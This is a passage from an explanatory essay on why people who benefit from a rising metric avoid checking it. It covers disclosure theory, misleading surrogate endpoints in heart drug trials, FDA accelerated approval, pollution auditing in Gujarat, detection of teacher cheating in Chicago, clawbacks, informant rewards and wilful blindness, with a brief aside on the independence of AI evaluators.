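| Beneficiary inquires and publishes a clean result | 30 | 4 |
| Beneficiary inquires, finds a false gain and keeps quiet | 0 | 16 |
| Beneficiary never inquires | 30 | 20 |

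A rise with a published inquiry is still real with probability 30/34, or 0.88. A rise without one is real with probability 30 / (30 + 16 + 20), or 0.45. Readers should therefore trust a rise without a published inquiry less than the 0.60 they would give it if they knew nothing about inquiries. This lower trust also affects the 50 of the 66 silent beneficiaries who never looked and so have no findings to hide.

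Silence should count more heavily against a rise when inquiries are common. If 90% of beneficiaries inquired, a rise met with silence would be real only 15% of the time. If 10% did, it would be real 58% of the time, only slightly less than 60%. When almost nobody asks, then, a beneficiary loses almost nothing by not asking, and even readers who reason well have little cause for suspicion.

The figure of 0.45 is also too high if beneficiaries have some idea whether their gains are real. Suppose 45 of the 60 with real gains inquire, but only 10 of the 40 with false ones do. The rises without a published inquiry are then 15 real ones and 38 false ones, so such a rise is real only 28% of the time.

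### Why silence does not give people away

In theory, suspicious readers should push almost everyone to disclose what they know. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, now called unravelling, in 1981. Suppose restaurants have hygiene ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can display the certificate in the window for free. If diners assumed that a restaurant without a certificate was average, or a 3, every restaurant with a 4 or 5 would display its rating. Diners would realise that the others had a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the restaurants with a 3 would display theirs too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would also display theirs. Only the 1s would have no reason to display their rating, and diners could infer that any restaurant without a certificate had a 1.

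*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the audience knows that the silent party has the information. The second condition often fails. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, and answered that shareholders can't tell whether a silent manager has any to release.

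To see how this stops the unravelling, suppose that inspectors have never visited half the restaurants, and that a restaurant can't prove this. The uninspected restaurants would average 3 if inspected. Restaurants with a 1 or 2 can hide among them, and diners who allow for this will treat any restaurant that displays no rating as about 2.6. A restaurant with a 3 still gains by displaying its rating, but one with a 2 does not. Diners therefore overrate the restaurants with a 1 or 2 and, on average, underrate the uninspected ones.

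*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says models of this kind share a common theme, which is that unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence someone has and that person can't prove they lack it. Most people who benefit from a metric are in this position. They can produce a report, but they can't easily prove that no report exists, or that the clean check they published was the only one they ran.

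Dye's silent managers may lack information through no fault of their own, but a person who benefits from a metric can choose not to seek it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) adds this choice to Dye's model by letting people decide whether to pay for evidence. Secrecy can even increase research, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a similar result from Henry (2009), in which people doing research that others cannot see may do more of it to overcome the suspicion that they publish selectively.

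This only helps if the audience is suspicious enough, and real audiences often aren't. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could choose whether to share private information with a receiver revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers did not distrust silence enough unless they got repeated feedback. People who rely on a metric seldom get such feedback, because only an inquiry would show them which rises were real. In the earlier example, a reader who still assumed that 60% of silent rises were real would expect about 40 of the 66 to be real, when only 30 are.

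Organizations with good results sometimes stay silent too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research that found top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another study found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them either. These schools and restaurants may have felt that their reputation was enough. Silence is therefore more suspicious from a beneficiary with no independent reputation than from one whose work people already know.

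### Drugs that improved the heartbeat and increased deaths

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint. It is a laboratory or imaging measure that they use in place of something patients care about, such as survival or symptoms. In cancer trials, for example, they often use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for longer survival.

A well-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to premature beats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm. A drug that suppressed these beats therefore seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this by giving patients one of three such drugs or a placebo.

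The part of the trial testing the drugs encainide and flecainide included 1,498 people, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. In a 1989 interim analysis, the researchers found more deaths among patients on the two drugs than among those on the placebo, and they stopped this part early. They compared the third drug, moricizine, with a placebo in a second trial, and stopped that too because more patients on the drug were dying.

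The drugs did suppress the premature beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that patients on the drugs had about as many rhythm disturbances and interruptions to the heart's blood supply as patients on the placebo, but died of them more often. A doctor who judged the treatment by the patient's heartbeat would have seen an improvement while the risk of death went up. The treatment is a plain example of a counterproductive cause, and neither the doctor nor the patient had gamed anything.

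*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines have applied the trial's result too broadly, by warning against such drugs in other heart conditions where nobody has relevant data. The trial's patients had scarred hearts, and few had received treatment to restore the blood supply. That objection concerns which other patients should avoid the drugs, and it doesn't make the surrogate reliable for patients like those in the trial.

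A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, is a clearer case of researchers counting deaths but judging the drug by a different measure. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. By the sixth week, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues still concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

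Their conclusion had some support. At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo. But these counts excluded patients who had died. If the deaths count as failures, the totals become 11 of 33 (33%) and 14 of 35 (40%), and most of the drug's advantage disappears.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two accounts of what went wrong with this class of drugs. Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about how a drug works in the body. Holman puts more weight on the drug companies' financial interests and sees a massive case of sponsorship bias. The two accounts are compatible. The reasoning about extra beats was plausible enough to satisfy honest doctors, and companies already selling the drugs had little reason to test it.

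### Accelerated approval

American law allows companies to sell some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or better. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines can be sold, has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. More than 80% of these approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

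The company has little reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. It can already sell the drug, so a good result mostly protects existing sales, while a bad one could end them. In the earlier payoff inequality, v is small and B is large. Pivotal trials, the main trials that support an approval, cost a median of about $19 million, according to *From Signal to Certainty*. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 25% chance of failing its confirmatory trial. Each year of delay is then worth an average of $50 million to the company, more than twice the cost of a typical trial. Even if someone else paid for the trial, the company would still gain by finishing it late.

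Companies do have reasons to finish confirmatory trials. Doctors and insurers may hold back until they see better evidence, a trial that includes patients at an earlier stage of the disease can open up a larger market, and regulators can insist on completion. The record suggests these pressures were often too weak. Nearly half of the drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, although some of these approvals were recent. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval, a broader category, are still behind schedule or overdue.

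Among trials that did lead to a decision, most results favoured the company. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and had since received a final decision. The FDA converted 102 of them (77%) to regular approval, and the other 31 were withdrawn.

But regular approval doesn't always mean a large benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that a quarter of the drugs scored low on a standard European scale of clinical benefit when they received regular approval.

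The 77% also leaves out drugs that are still waiting for a decision, and those may be worse. Suppose that 75 of 100 drugs work, and that within five years companies report on 80% of the drugs that work and 40% of the drugs that don't. After five years, 15 drugs that work and 15 that don't are still waiting, so a waiting drug has a 50% chance of working, down from 75% at the start. The longer a trial goes unreported, the more doctors should discount the surrogate.

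Some evidence fits this pattern. Cancer drugs that turned out to improve survival or quality of life had faster confirmatory trials. Companies with good drugs may have hurried more, but a trial of a very effective drug can also produce a clear result sooner, whatever the company wants. The difference in speed therefore doesn't establish that any company stalled.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act to deal with the delays. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing an approval. Requiring an early start is sensible, since trials that began before approval tended to finish sooner. But in 100 of the 133 settled cases, the trial had already begun by the time of approval, so the requirement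 would have made a difference in only about a quarter of them.

It is too early to measure the law's full effect, because confirmatory trials take years and many drugs approved under the new rules are still in them. Recent cases are consistent with a stricter FDA. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that on 30 September 2026 the agency withdrew Zepzelca's 2020 accelerated approval for one group of lung cancer patients, because a confirmatory trial had failed to show that the drug extended their lives. Zepzelca is still approved, in combination with another medicine, for a different stage of treatment.

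Five days earlier, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had withdrawn their request for accelerated approval of another lung cancer drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan. Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* that the FDA had found their mid-stage data did not meet its requirements. Tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients, but BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC* reports that in December 2025 the FDA had halted the late-stage programme for about a month because more patients than expected were dying of a lung disease. The deaths came to light in the larger trial, which was already running.

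Neither case proves that the law works. The FDA could refuse weak applications before 2022, and its advisers were already voting against some accelerated approvals. *Mood music changes as FDA gets tough on early I-O nods* (The Pharma Letter, 2021) reports that in April 2021 they voted against particular uses of the cancer drugs Keytruda and Opdivo.

### The case for surrogates

Patients with a fatal disease may not live long enough to benefit from a survival trial. Suppose a new drug has a 75% chance of extending life by six months, and otherwise shortens it by two months because of side effects. A patient who takes it now gains an average of 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 4 months. It would be cruel to keep the drug off the market for several years to make certain it extends life, even though one such drug in four does harm. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*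 concludes that, for drugs with a real benefit, accelerated approval has saved patients a substantial amount of time.

This argument supports early approval, but it gives no reason to confirm the benefit late. While the trial is unfinished, patients keep taking the drug because it is a good bet. If it turns out to be the one in four, each patient who takes it loses two months that an earlier answer would have saved. A stronger case for acting on a surrogate leads more patients to depend on it, so more of them stand to lose if nobody finds out that it was wrong.

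### Do all proxies fail?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect proxy, whether in medicine, schools or search engines, faces pressure that tends to make the proxy diverge from the goal. In one of their examples, which resembles the cobra story, French officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails in 1902. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the bounty.

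On their account, the pressure arises when someone rewards or selects others according to the proxy, and the system is complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly different causes. In a school, for example, good teaching raises both test scores and understanding, practice papers raise mainly the scores, and a love of reading may improve understanding without raising scores. Rewarding scores encourages good teaching, but it also moves effort towards practice papers, possibly at the expense of reading.

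None of this requires anyone to cheat. John and colleagues apply the same idea to addiction. The brain uses dopamine, a chemical messenger, as a rough signal of how valuable something is. Addictive drugs raise that signal directly, so the brain overvalues the drug without any intent to game the signal. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which selection alone made laboratories' methods less careful, fits the theory equally well.

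Oliver Braganza, one of the four authors, argued earlier in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target. He also points out that the proxy must be available in time to decide the competition. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information doesn't exist yet. Clinical trials use surrogate endpoints for the same reason.

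Pressure doesn't always lead to failure. John and colleagues expect a proxy to stay closer to its goal when the people or systems that use it also face consequences. A peahen that picks a mate by a misleading tail has weaker offspring, and a firm that pays for the wrong thing can go out of business. They expect the worst failures where the user of the proxy faces no such consequences, as in some human institutions. This fits the English health targets, where ministers gained from the same figures as the hospitals. It also explains why inquiry matters, since inquiry is one of the few forces that can push a proxy back towards its goal.

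The theory is so broad that it can explain either outcome, since a proxy's failure can be put down to strong pressure and its success to something that constrained the pressure. To make a real prediction, someone would have to measure the pressure and the constraints in advance. John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more likely to fail. The English targets for hospital admission are a reason for caution, because managers' jobs depended on them and waits still fell. The theory is more helpful for deciding which metrics to examine than for concluding that a particular rise is false.

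### When everyone scores well

Even if every gain is real, a measure can become less useful. The sociologists Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta called the weak link between performance and its indicators the performance paradox. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise the four processes that Meyer and Gupta thought responsible:

- Positive learning: people get better at the work, until nearly everyone does well on the measure.
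- Perverse learning: people find out what the measure covers and manipulate it, or neglect everything else.
- Selection: an organisation replaces poor performers with better ones, so the remaining people differ less.
- Suppression: people ignore the differences in performance that remain.

Two of these processes involve real improvement but still make it harder to tell good performers from bad. Meyer (2003) argues in *The running down of performance measures* that as people's scores on a measure improve, the differences between them usually shrink, whether or not actual performance improves.

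The formula for regression to the mean gives the size of this effect. Suppose hospitals' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 5. Quality then accounts for 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of the variation in scores, and a hospital that scores 5 points above another is on average 4 points better. If the weaker hospitals catch up and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 2.5, quality accounts for only 20% of the variation. The same 5-point lead then reflects an average quality difference of only 1 point, so a bonus for the top scorer would now depend mostly on luck instead of good work.

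Success and manipulation can look the same on a chart, since scores rise and bunch together in both cases. Van Thiel and Leeuw give an example from the British health service, which had agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation. The average recorded wait fell, but patients waited just as long as before, because the wait was counted only from the first hospital consultation and hospitals had postponed those consultations.

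In their other example, the Dutch police appeared to be getting worse because the percentage of crimes they solved was falling, although they were arresting more offenders and more of those offenders were being prosecuted and punished. The researchers Wiebrens and Essers traced the fall to changes in crime. For instance, the police were arresting more groups who had committed a crime together, which reduced the number of solved crimes per arrest. The police had good reason to welcome this explanation of a bad number, while hospitals had no such reason to want anyone to explain the shorter waits.

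In *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, Meyer (2002) concludes that every measure of a firm's performance is second best, because investors want to know how much money the firm will make in future. He also observes that measures become worse at separating good work from bad as they are used, which he calls the "use-it-and-lose-it principle", and that managers respond by constantly changing them. A new measure may separate good work from bad again for a while, but it also breaks the data series, making it harder to tell whether the gains on the old measure were real.

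## Checks that change who looks and who pays

A new measure leaves the decision to ask why it rises with the same people as before. Other remedies bring in someone else to ask, or change what the beneficiary stands to lose by not asking. In the earlier inequality, a beneficiary asks about a gain only if

(1 − p)(qL − B) + pv > c

where p is the chance that the gain is real, q the chance of exposure if it is false, L the resulting loss, B the reward, v the extra value of a confirmed gain and c the cost of asking. An outside audit mainly raises q, and recoverable pay raises L. But an auditor who wants to keep a client also gains from a good number, so the same inequality applies to the auditor.

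### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

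Under the existing rules, auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Neither rule stopped a plant from seeking out a lenient auditor.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Chance put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

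- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

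Under the old rules, an auditor's reward for a favourable report (B) was repeat business. Random assignment and central payment removed most of that reward. The repeat readings raised q. An auditor who invented figures at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, had an 89% chance of being rechecked at least once. Paying auditors for accuracy made an honest reading worth more to them than a careless one.

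Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, and the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
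| New rules | 39% | 14% |

If plants had kept their emissions just under the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher for auditors under the old rules than for the colleges. The new rules cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting, as the table shows.

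Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings make the estimated effect larger. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

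The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator acted against a plant that had exceeded the limit by less than 50%, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment in which the regulator raised its own inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the threat of punishment was still too remote. In the inequality, raising q has little effect if L stays small.

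### Why the parts are hard to separate

The Gujarat experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without rechecks can just keep the extra money. With rechecks but no random assignment, auditors still have a reason to look lenient to future clients. Auditors who are randomly assigned but paid too little still can't afford to take the measurements.

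Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else could have changed then too. Audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there as well.

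Someone has to pay for audits even when they find nothing. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive, since the estimate of pollution damage may not suit Gujarat and the costs leave out part of what plants spent on cleaning up. They also warn that the benefits could shrink over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

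Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay them a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the state's guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

India has since adopted only part of this design in national rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules require random assignment but leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to a client but don't address the conflict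 of interest that payment itself can create. It also reports that state pollution boards had 5,671 vacancies among 11,562 posts, so the boards may have few people to act on an honest report.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

The Gujarat auditors often invented figures, but an auditor can favour a client without meaning to. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party, even though no real client or fee was at stake. Threatening to punish dishonest auditors would not remove this bias, because the auditors may believe what they report.

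Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency for their ratings, and investors paid the other. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Complete independence also has a drawback. An accountant may need months to learn how a large company keeps its books, and would lose much of that knowledge if assigned a new client at random every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, which give auditors time to understand the client but also to become friendly with the people whose work they are checking.

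AI companies face the same trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see training records and unreleased models that outsiders can't. But if the developer chooses the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, it has the same power over them as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor.

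Later that month, six technology companies, including both developers, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could legally abandon it, although dropping the auditor would probably attract attention. The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to ask who appoints these auditors and who rechecks their work, but it doesn't show that the same remedy would suit AI. Engineering colleges could repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, while experts still disagree about how to measure many AI risks.

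### Finding cheating in the answer sheets

An investigator can sometimes detect a false gain using data an organisation already holds. From 1996, Chicago's public schools risked probation if too few pupils did well on a yearly reading test, and some pupils had to pass tests in reading and maths to move up a grade. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to find classrooms where teachers or other staff had probably changed pupils' answers.

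They first used each child's other test scores and background to estimate how likely the child was to give each answer. Then they looked for classes whose answers departed from this pattern, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or missing easy questions but answering hard ones correctly. They also looked for classes that made an unusually large gain one year and a small gain, or a loss, the next. Real learning should partly last, but altered answers don't help a child on the next year's test.

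Neither sign is enough by itself, since a good teacher can produce a large gain and odd answers can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated the amount of cheating from how often the two occurred together. In an invented example, 5% of ordinary classes have a large rise followed by a fall, but 100 of the 400 classes with the strangest answers (25%) do. Chance would explain about 20 of those 100, and the other 80 probably cheated. From the real data, Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reports an estimate of 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) puts serious cheating at a minimum of 4% to 5%.

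In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, gave Jacob and Levitt a chance to test their method for detecting cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the district retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original exam. Specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. The researchers had to choose classes by the pupils' answers and that year's score gains, because the next year's scores did not exist yet.

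They suspected 76 of the classes and included the others for comparison. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year, and reading scores changed as follows on the retest:

| Class | Average change on the retest |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without an unusually large gain | −8.8 |
| Anonymous allegation of cheating | −6.8 |
| Large gain with ordinary answers | Small rise |
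| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |

Pupils in every class knew that the retest didn't count. Some may have tried less hard as a result, but that can't explain why the suspected classes lost so much more. Regression to the mean can't easily explain it either, because the classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept their reading gains. None of those classes lost more than 7 points in reading, while over 80% of the most suspicious classes did. The maths results were similar but less clear-cut.

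The method can therefore clear teachers as well as cast suspicion on them. In the inequality, it raises both q and v, since a teacher with a real gain can now distinguish it from a false one. Using data to choose which classes to retest also makes better use of a limited budget. If 4% of classes cheated, 120 random retests would reach about five of them, whereas the targeted retests led the district to investigate 29 classrooms. Some random checks are still worthwhile because they can reach people who have learned to avoid the statistical warning signs.

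Before this, the district had retested about 100 classes each year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case of disciplinary action in the previous decade. After the new investigations, the student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that six teachers had lost their jobs and three principals had received reprimands. Education Next says that early results for 2003 suggested less cheating. The punishments may have worked, or teachers may have become more careful to hide their cheating, for example by changing a few different answers for each child.

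The method can't detect every kind of inflated score. Teachers can give pupils extra time or drill them on the kinds of question that usually come up, and neither leaves the same traces in the answers.

### Tests that carry no reward

A class that has practised the usual questions would probably do well on Chicago's retest too, since it was another version of the same exam. Researchers check whether pupils have learned the subject more broadly by comparing their results with results on a different test that nobody has a reason to prepare for. In the United States they often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils and doesn't score individual schools.

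The share of a gain that carries over is roughly

gain on the low-stakes test / gain on the high-stakes test

with both gains in standard deviations. In Kentucky, which rewarded and penalised schools for their results on a state test, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that maths scores on that test rose about four times as much as the state's scores on the national one between 1992 and 1996. Only about a quarter of the gain carried over. Jacob and Levitt cite similar findings from other places, where much of the gain on high-stakes tests did not appear on other tests of seemingly the same skills.

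When scores rise more on the state test than on the national test, the extra gain may still reflect real learning, because the state may have taught useful material that the national test leaves out. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this has little effect on the gain if their effort stays about the same from year to year. A more serious limitation is that a test that doesn't score individual schools can't show which ones have inflated their results. If it did score each school, officials would be tempted to reward schools for high scores, and teachers would start preparing pupils for that test too.

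### Taking back the reward

Employers can also make a false gain less attractive by delaying a bonus or reserving the right to take it back, but this alone doesn't give the beneficiary a reason to ask why the metric rose. If the only penalty for a false gain is the return of the bonus, L equals B and the bracket in the inequality becomes (q − 1)B, which is negative unless exposure is certain. The beneficiary would lose the bonus by admitting that the gain was false, but might keep it by staying quiet.

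Recovery helps more when the beneficiary has something else to lose. In the original example, with L at 300, asking became worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 35%. If exposure also meant returning a bonus of 100, that threshold would fall to about 26%. Holding the bonus back for several years gives others more time to discover the problem, and it saves the employer from trying to recover money the employee may have spent.

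Under a rule the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must take back any bonus pay from the previous three years that its executives would not have received under the corrected figures. The rule applies even if the executives did nothing wrong.

The evidence comes mostly from companies that adopted clawback policies voluntarily. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, found that these companies corrected their accounts less often afterwards. They may have made fewer errors, but because a correction triggers the loss of pay, executives also have a new reason to resist one.

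A later paper by the same researchers, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), gives another reason for caution. Companies with recovery policies relied less on accounting choices to improve their profits, but made up for it by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. Total manipulation did not fall, and research cuts are harder to reverse than misleading accounting entries.

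### Paying people to expose false gains

Rewarding informants raises q for everyone whose colleagues might know the truth. Suppose ten people know that a gain is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the combined chance rises to about 40%, which is enough to make asking worthwhile in the original example. The SEC offers informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

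Insiders can also notice things that a statistical method misses. Anonymous informants accused four Chicago classes, none of which would have met the researchers' threshold for suspicion, yet their scores fell on the retest. Four classes are too few to show how reliable such tips are. A reward of this kind is paid only if someone has broken the law, so it gives nobody a reason to report that a manager's excellent year was luck.

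Short sellers can profit from a false number without inside knowledge. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they gain if they discover that a company is worth less than other investors think. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Karpoff and Lou studied companies that had misstated their accounts. Short selling in their shares rose over the 19 months before the misstatements became public, and the misconduct came to light sooner when short selling was heavier.

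An SEC experiment provides tentative evidence that short sellers also deter manipulation. From 2005, the SEC lifted certain restrictions on short selling for about a third of a large group of American companies. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that those companies manipulated their reported profits less while the experiment lasted. But many other researchers have used the same experiment to look for effects on different outcomes. Heath and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reusing Natural Experiments* that when so many people search the same data, some effects will appear by chance, and that many of the published findings from this experiment may be false positives.

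Short sellers have their own bias, since they profit from a falling price whether or not their criticism is fair. They also need an asset they can sell, so short selling can't serve as a check on schools or hospital waiting lists.

### When the law treats avoidance as knowledge

When the penalty is heavier for people who knew a gain was false, courts can make ignorance less advantageous by treating anyone who deliberately avoided the truth as though they knew it. American lawyers call this wilful blindness.

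The Supreme Court set out a test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied it. The fryer had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to American retailers.

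Pentalpha was liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew that their sales infringed it. The court held that wilful blindness was enough. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. Pentalpha had commissioned an inquiry from a lawyer but withheld the information the lawyer needed most.

In the earlier example, the beneficiary who could hide the answer stood to lose 600 if they knew it and 300 if they didn't, which put the left side of the inequality at −5.5. If a court would impose a loss of 600 in both cases, the left side returns to 3.5. The beneficiary no longer gains from ignorance, but still wouldn't pay 5 for an inquiry.

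The legal test is also much narrower than a duty to ask. The Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where a person knows of a substantial risk but does nothing about it, and from negligence, where they should have known of the risk but didn't. The Atlanta investigators' finding that senior staff "knew, or should have known" about cheating would not by itself establish wilful blindness. A manager who tells an analyst not to send a report might meet the test, but one who passes on a surprisingly good figure despite a slight doubt probably would not.

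## Checks that fix the inquiry before the result is known

It is easier for a manager to decide to check a figure before it exists than when the manager has only a slight doubt and people are already praising it. If the manager agrees in January to run the same check on any change of more than 5% in June, up or down, nobody yet knows whom the check will hurt.

The beneficiary also expects to lose less by agreeing to a check early. In the original example, asking about a gain left the beneficiary 22.5 worse off on average. If there is a one-in-five chance that the metric will rise enough to require a check, promising the check beforehand leaves the beneficiary only 4.5 worse off on average. A reputation for openness could well be worth that much. But once the metric has risen, the expected loss is 22.5 again, so the promise has to be hard to break.

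### Hiding the result until the method is final

Blind analysis hides the result until the method is final. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* presents it as a guard against the habit of ending the search for bugs once the result agrees with theory.

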